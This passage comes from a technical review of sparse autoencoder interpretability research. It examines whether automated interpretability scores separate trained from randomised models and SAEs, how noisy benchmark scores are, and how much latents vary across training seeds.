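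Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU partly for its slightly better balance of sparsity and fidelity, and partly because it allows a direct penalty on high-frequency latents. A latent's frequency is the average of its on/off state over a batch, and JumpReLU training already has an approximate gradient for that state. The JumpReLU paper proposed this kind of penalty and noted that it was hard to see how to do the same with TopK. Gemma Scope 2 adds the frequency penalty to a main penalty that steers L0 towards a chosen target.

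The targets make it easier to compare SAEs at equal sparsity. For four layers of each Gemma 3 model, the collection has residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150 at each width. For one combination of width and L0, McDougall and colleagues also trained SAEs from different random starting points. Researchers could use these to measure how much the interpretable share varies with the starting point alone. A gap between two encoders would have to exceed that variation to be evidence that encoder type affects the share.

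## Can the scores detect real differences?

Most comparisons of width, L0 and encoder type rely on automated scores, so it matters what makes these scores rise or fall. One way to find out is to score dictionaries with known weaknesses, such as those with random directions or those for an untrained language model. Another is to score the same dictionary several times and see how much the result varies.

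### Dictionaries for untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of each weight matrix
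- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs

The TopK SAEs had an L0 of 32 and 64 latents for each dimension of the activation vector. The researchers trained them at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 random latents from each SAE and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

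In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's finding in *Towards Monosemanticity* that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues show the scores only in charts. With 100 latents per SAE and a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error for a difference between two SAEs is about 0.04, so smaller gaps could have gone unnoticed at any one layer.

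The latents themselves were different. One latent from a fully randomised model is active on the token "Stark", whether in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" or the name of a lighting company. Another is active on "lat", including the middle of "superlativeness" and of the Russian surname "Dovlatov". To measure this, the researchers calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens:

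$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

Here $q_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, measured on the texts that activate it most. With logarithms to base 2, $H$ is 0 for a latent that is active only on "Stark" and 3 for one that is equally active on eight tokens. In trained models, $H$ rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract concepts. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many tokens and still got high scores.

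Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but $z$ is the same sparse list, so an SAE can still find the features. In experiments with small random networks, the outputs sometimes looked sparser than the inputs, so random networks may also add sparse structure. The researchers leave open which effect matters more.

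Scores rose with model size in every version except the control, and the number of latents rose too, from about 33,000 to 262,000. The researchers suspect that latents in larger SAEs are more specific, which makes the judge's task easier. If so, scores can rise with width even when the language model has no learned concepts to split, although model size could also explain the rise.

An extra test on the 1-billion-parameter model used SAEs with a thirty-second of the usual width and an L0 of 4. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the usual ones but had similar interpretability scores. Narrower SAEs usually score lower and sparser ones score higher, so the effects of the two changes may have cancelled out.

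### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

| Baseline | Random part | Trained part |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions, fixed throughout | The whole encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Starting decoder directions; each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start | The whole encoder, and the decoder within this limit |
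| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions, fixed throughout | Activation thresholds and the decoder |

When a direction in the soft-frozen decoder drifts beyond the permitted range, the training program moves it back to the edge of that range. The idea came from watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

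Korznikov and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. GPT-4o mini described 200 live latents from each SAE at an L0 of 160. For each latent, it then judged 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 that don't. With BatchTopK, the fully trained SAE had a mean score of 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, the margin of error for this difference is 0.024, so we can't tell from this test which SAE is better. The researchers scored only one training run per SAE for interpretability.

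The versions differed more clearly in reconstruction. With JumpReLU, the trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen decoder 79%, the frozen decoder 58% and the frozen encoder 60%.

The researchers conclude that high scores on standard tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features, though they present this as a criticism of the tests and not of SAEs in general. They calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of lying within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any given feature. That rules out a close match, but a soft-frozen direction can still learn a lot, because it can take the form $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any perpendicular direction learned in training. Its cosine similarity with a real feature can reach about 0.6. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter test because its directions can't move.

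### Why some random SAEs score well and others don't

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that an SAE with random weights had much lower simulation scores than trained SAEs. Their experiment randomised different things from the two studies above, so the results may not contradict each other. Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and included further controls. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but had another latent's direction. Another version had random weights throughout and a threshold chosen to give the same L0.

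| Control | Language model | Encoder | Decoder | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Random | Trained | Trained | Similar to trained models, especially large ones |
| Korznikov and colleagues, soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Trained | Near random start | 0.88, compared with 0.90 |
| Chanin, shuffled decoder | Trained | Trained | Shuffled | 0.790, compared with 0.790 |
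| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | Trained | Random directions, trained thresholds | Trained | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Chanin, random SAE | Trained | Random | Random | 0.694, compared with 0.790 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, random SAE | Trained | Random | Random | Much lower than trained SAEs |

The results agree once we account for the encoder, since scores stay high when it is trained and are low when it is random. Automated scores depend only on which texts activate a latent, and the encoder alone determines this. Shuffling the decoder therefore ruins the reconstruction but can't change the score except by chance.

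It is less obvious why an encoder trained with random decoder directions has latents that are easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but have not confirmed this.

Some latents are meaningful even with a random encoder, because some random directions happen to respond to related words. This would explain why 30% of the frozen-encoder latents score above 0.7 and why the random SAE in the JumpReLU paper had a mean score above zero. But a score of 0.694 on SAEBench's test is no better than the 0.71 that a judge gets by always answering "no" when none of the random texts activates the latent.

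### Variation when the same SAE is scored again

Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times on each of four public SAEs, with a different random seed each time. A new seed changes which 1,000 latents the interpretability test samples, and the judge's answers can also vary.

| SAE | Mean score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation with the same latents each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
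| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.868 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

For two SAEs scored once each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

$$|\Delta|^* = t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 0.004 \times 1.41 \approx 0.016$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ allows for the fact that it comes from only five runs. This is a small amount of noise, and Chanin considers the test reliable enough for most comparisons from a single scoring run.

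The differences between good dictionaries may also be small. The random SAE and the trained one scored only 0.096 apart. Replacing 10% of a trained dictionary's latents with random ones would therefore lower its mean score by about 0.010, too little to detect reliably in a single comparison. By this estimate, about 17% of the latents would have to be random to lower the mean by 0.016, the smallest drop detectable with one scoring run per dictionary. A dictionary's share of interpretable latents could thus change considerably with little effect on its mean score.

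How this noise compares with the reported gaps depends on the setting:

- **Width.** The two Gemma SAEs in the table differ by 0.019, just above the threshold for single runs. Over five runs each, the difference is clearly larger than the noise. Chanin doesn't give the L0 of the wider SAE, so a difference in sparsity could account for some of it. The trend in SAEBench's own SAEs, from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, is also unlikely to be noise. If width had no effect, scores would rise from the narrowest to the widest dictionary in all seven encoder types only once in 128 times.
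- **L0.** The drop in the interpretable share of Naihin and Stambler's SAEs between $K = 10$ and $K = 160$ was about three times the sampling error. SAEBench gives no figures for L0 to compare with the 0.016 threshold.
- **Encoder.** Karvonen and colleagues write that automated interpretability often struggles to distinguish SAE architectures. A gap of less than 0.016 between two encoders in SAEBench, based on one SAE each, would not be reliable.

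Changing the test's set-up can shift a score more than any of this noise. The 16,000-latent Gemma SAE scored 0.820 in the standard test but 0.790 in the controls, for which Chanin sampled 200 latents instead of 1,000. A smaller sample makes a score less precise but shouldn't lower it on average. The gap is also about five times its standard error, so some other difference between the two set-ups probably contributed. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from exactly the same procedure.

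### Separating SAEs during training

A score can be repeatable and still fail to separate good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin therefore trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and scored them at intervals over 1.5 billion training tokens. Two used BatchTopK and two used Matryoshka training, with one of each pair at an L0 of 50 and the other at 100. Automated interpretability scores rose during training for all four, as expected if training improves the dictionary. Similarly, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored worse, particularly in later layers.

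To compare the tests, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the size of the random fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next:

| Test | Spread between SAEs divided by fluctuations |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Sparse probing with five datasets | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

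Chanin describes choosing the best SAE from a single checkpoint as roughly a coin flip for tests at the low end of the scale. That seems too pessimistic for automated interpretability. If both the differences and the fluctuations are normally distributed, a ratio of 1.8 means that one checkpoint ranks two such SAEs correctly about 84% of the time. But these SAEs differ in encoder, L0 or both, and each was trained only once, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the order would hold after retraining.

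A second experiment covered this with four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested parts of the dictionary each training step used. Chanin trained each version three times, for 300 million tokens, and split the variance in the scores by source:

| Source of variance | Share for automated interpretability |
|---|---|
| Version of the SAE | 16% |
| Training seed | 11% |
| Change between checkpoints | 72% |

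In simulations with no real difference between the versions, the first share exceeded 10% about one time in fifty and exceeded 20% less than one time in a thousand. A share of 16% is therefore weak evidence that the versions differ. The versions ranked in a similar order across the three training runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, but the top version wasn't the same in every run. Some of the change between checkpoints is real improvement during training, so the table understates how well the test separates the versions at any one stage.

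Researchers often compare SAEs that are this similar, for example after changing one detail of an encoder. For such comparisons, Chanin found that only the basic reconstruction measures, some forms of sparse probing and RAVEL's combined score gave a clear signal.

### SAEs for data with known features

The most direct way to check a test is to apply it to SAEs whose true quality is known. Chanin did this with artificial activations built from 16,384 known feature directions. Chanin audited 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, across five encoder types and seven L0 values, and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the known ones.

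This experiment could not include automated interpretability, because the artificial features have no meaning in language and there are no texts for a judge to read. Automated interpretability scores therefore have no direct validation against ground truth. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features or combinations of features that the SAEs were large enough to learn.

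Two SAEBench tests failed the audit. Targeted probe perturbation scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the true match when ten latents were switched off, which is the standard setting. With 50 or more switched off, scores fell as the SAEs trained. Spurious correlation removal, which includes the gender-removal test, had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents switched off but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin also advises against using RAVEL's two component scores separately, because they are too noisy.

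This weakens some of the evidence on how well different encoders and L0 values separate concepts. The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs' advantage comes partly from gender removal, although they also did much better on feature absorption, which the audit didn't cover. The case for an L0 above 400 relies on targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL, and of those scores only RAVEL's combined score passed the audit.

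RAVEL also complements the interpretability test because it depends on the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder, RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, while the interpretability score didn't change. Using both tests, researchers can therefore check when a latent is active and what its direction does.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 3,200 artificial features, some much more common than others. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Encoders with similar reconstruction accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many of the true features they recover. On language models, randomised versions of TopK again came close to the trained SAE, so this experiment doesn't show that TopK is better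 for those models.

### Training the same SAE twice

Most comparisons use one SAE for each combination of settings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the random seed matters. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. An algorithm then matched the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

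Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

The overlap depends on all three settings being compared. It fell as dictionaries became wider and as more latents were active. It was higher for ReLU and gated SAEs than for TopK, and longer training increased it. One run therefore gives a less complete picture of a wide TopK dictionary than of a narrow ReLU one.

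Two SAEs can have the same interpretable share even if their latents differ. If each run drew 131,000 latents independently from a large pool in which 60% are interpretable, the share would vary by only about 0.1 percentage points from run to run. The variation would be larger if seeds affected the dictionary as a whole, for instance by changing the number of dead latents or the balance between common and rare concepts.

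Chanin's Matryoshka experiment suggests that such effects on the mean score are modest. The seed accounted for 11% of the variance, and up to 8 of those 11 percentage points could come from fluctuations between checkpoints that remained after averaging over nine of them. But the experiment covered only closely related SAEs with the same encoder, width and L0. Nobody has measured the variation between seeds for the large dictionaries central to the width comparisons. The first Gemma Scope collection can't be used to measure it because all its SAEs started from the same seed, according to what Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose.

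Retraining matters more for studies that track particular latents across dictionaries. If a latent in a narrow SAE has no counterpart in a wider one, the cause may be the random seed rather than the width, since the latent might also be missing from a second narrow SAE. A researcher would need to train SAEs with several seeds at each width to separate the two causes.

In the Pythia SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared with more seeds also tend to be easier to describe, as measured by detection scores, although many unshared latents scored well too. One unshared latent, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE was largely unrelated and scored 0.56.

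In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than in the earlier study, probably in part because the dictionaries were narrower (16,384 latents) and a match required only similar decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

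The researchers compared latents that reappeared in at least 95% of runs with those that reappeared in at most 5%. The stable group had 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. Switching off unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction far less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower frequency.

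Together, the unstable latents' directions cover much the same part of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. But each run divides that part up differently, as two people might draw different districts within the same city limits. Each district may be easy to describe, even though neither set of boundaries is the correct one.

### Ranking dictionaries by how easy they are to describe

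One reply to these criticisms is that the interpretable-latent rate was only meant to measure how many latents a person can understand, not whether they match the model's own concepts. A latent that is active only on "Stark" is easy to understand, even if it comes from a random language model. On this view, the high scores for random models are correct, and scores can still show which dictionary is easier to describe.

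The controls largely support the view that the scores can detect real differences. Scores are low for random encoders and for inputs without consistent structure, where there is little to describe. They rise during training, and they tend to be higher for stable latents, which reappear in other runs, a property the test doesn't measure. Stable latents are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, so the detection test's bias towards rare latents can't explain their higher scores.

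The audit supports the reply only for fairly large differences. Automated interpretability scores can distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, and usually an early stage of training from a late one. The ranking of dictionaries that differ in one training detail is uncertain unless researchers train several SAEs per setting.

Repeated scoring also can't reveal bias. If rare latents get extra points because the inactive texts are too easy, they will get them in every run, and the standard deviation will still be 0.004. Chanin notes more generally that any repeatable function of the latents could pass the tests for noise and separation, whether or not it measures quality. The audit therefore shows that a difference of 0.019 between two widths is repeatable, but not that the wider dictionary's latents are easier to describe.

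Researchers could test for this bias by controlling the share of interpretable latents in a dictionary. They could replace 10%, 20% or 30% of a trained SAE's encoder directions with random ones, and set the thresholds so that each replacement is active as often as the latent it replaces. Doing this at several widths would show how many points the score drops for each latent lost, and whether the same loss lowers the score less in a wide dictionary, where latents are active less often.
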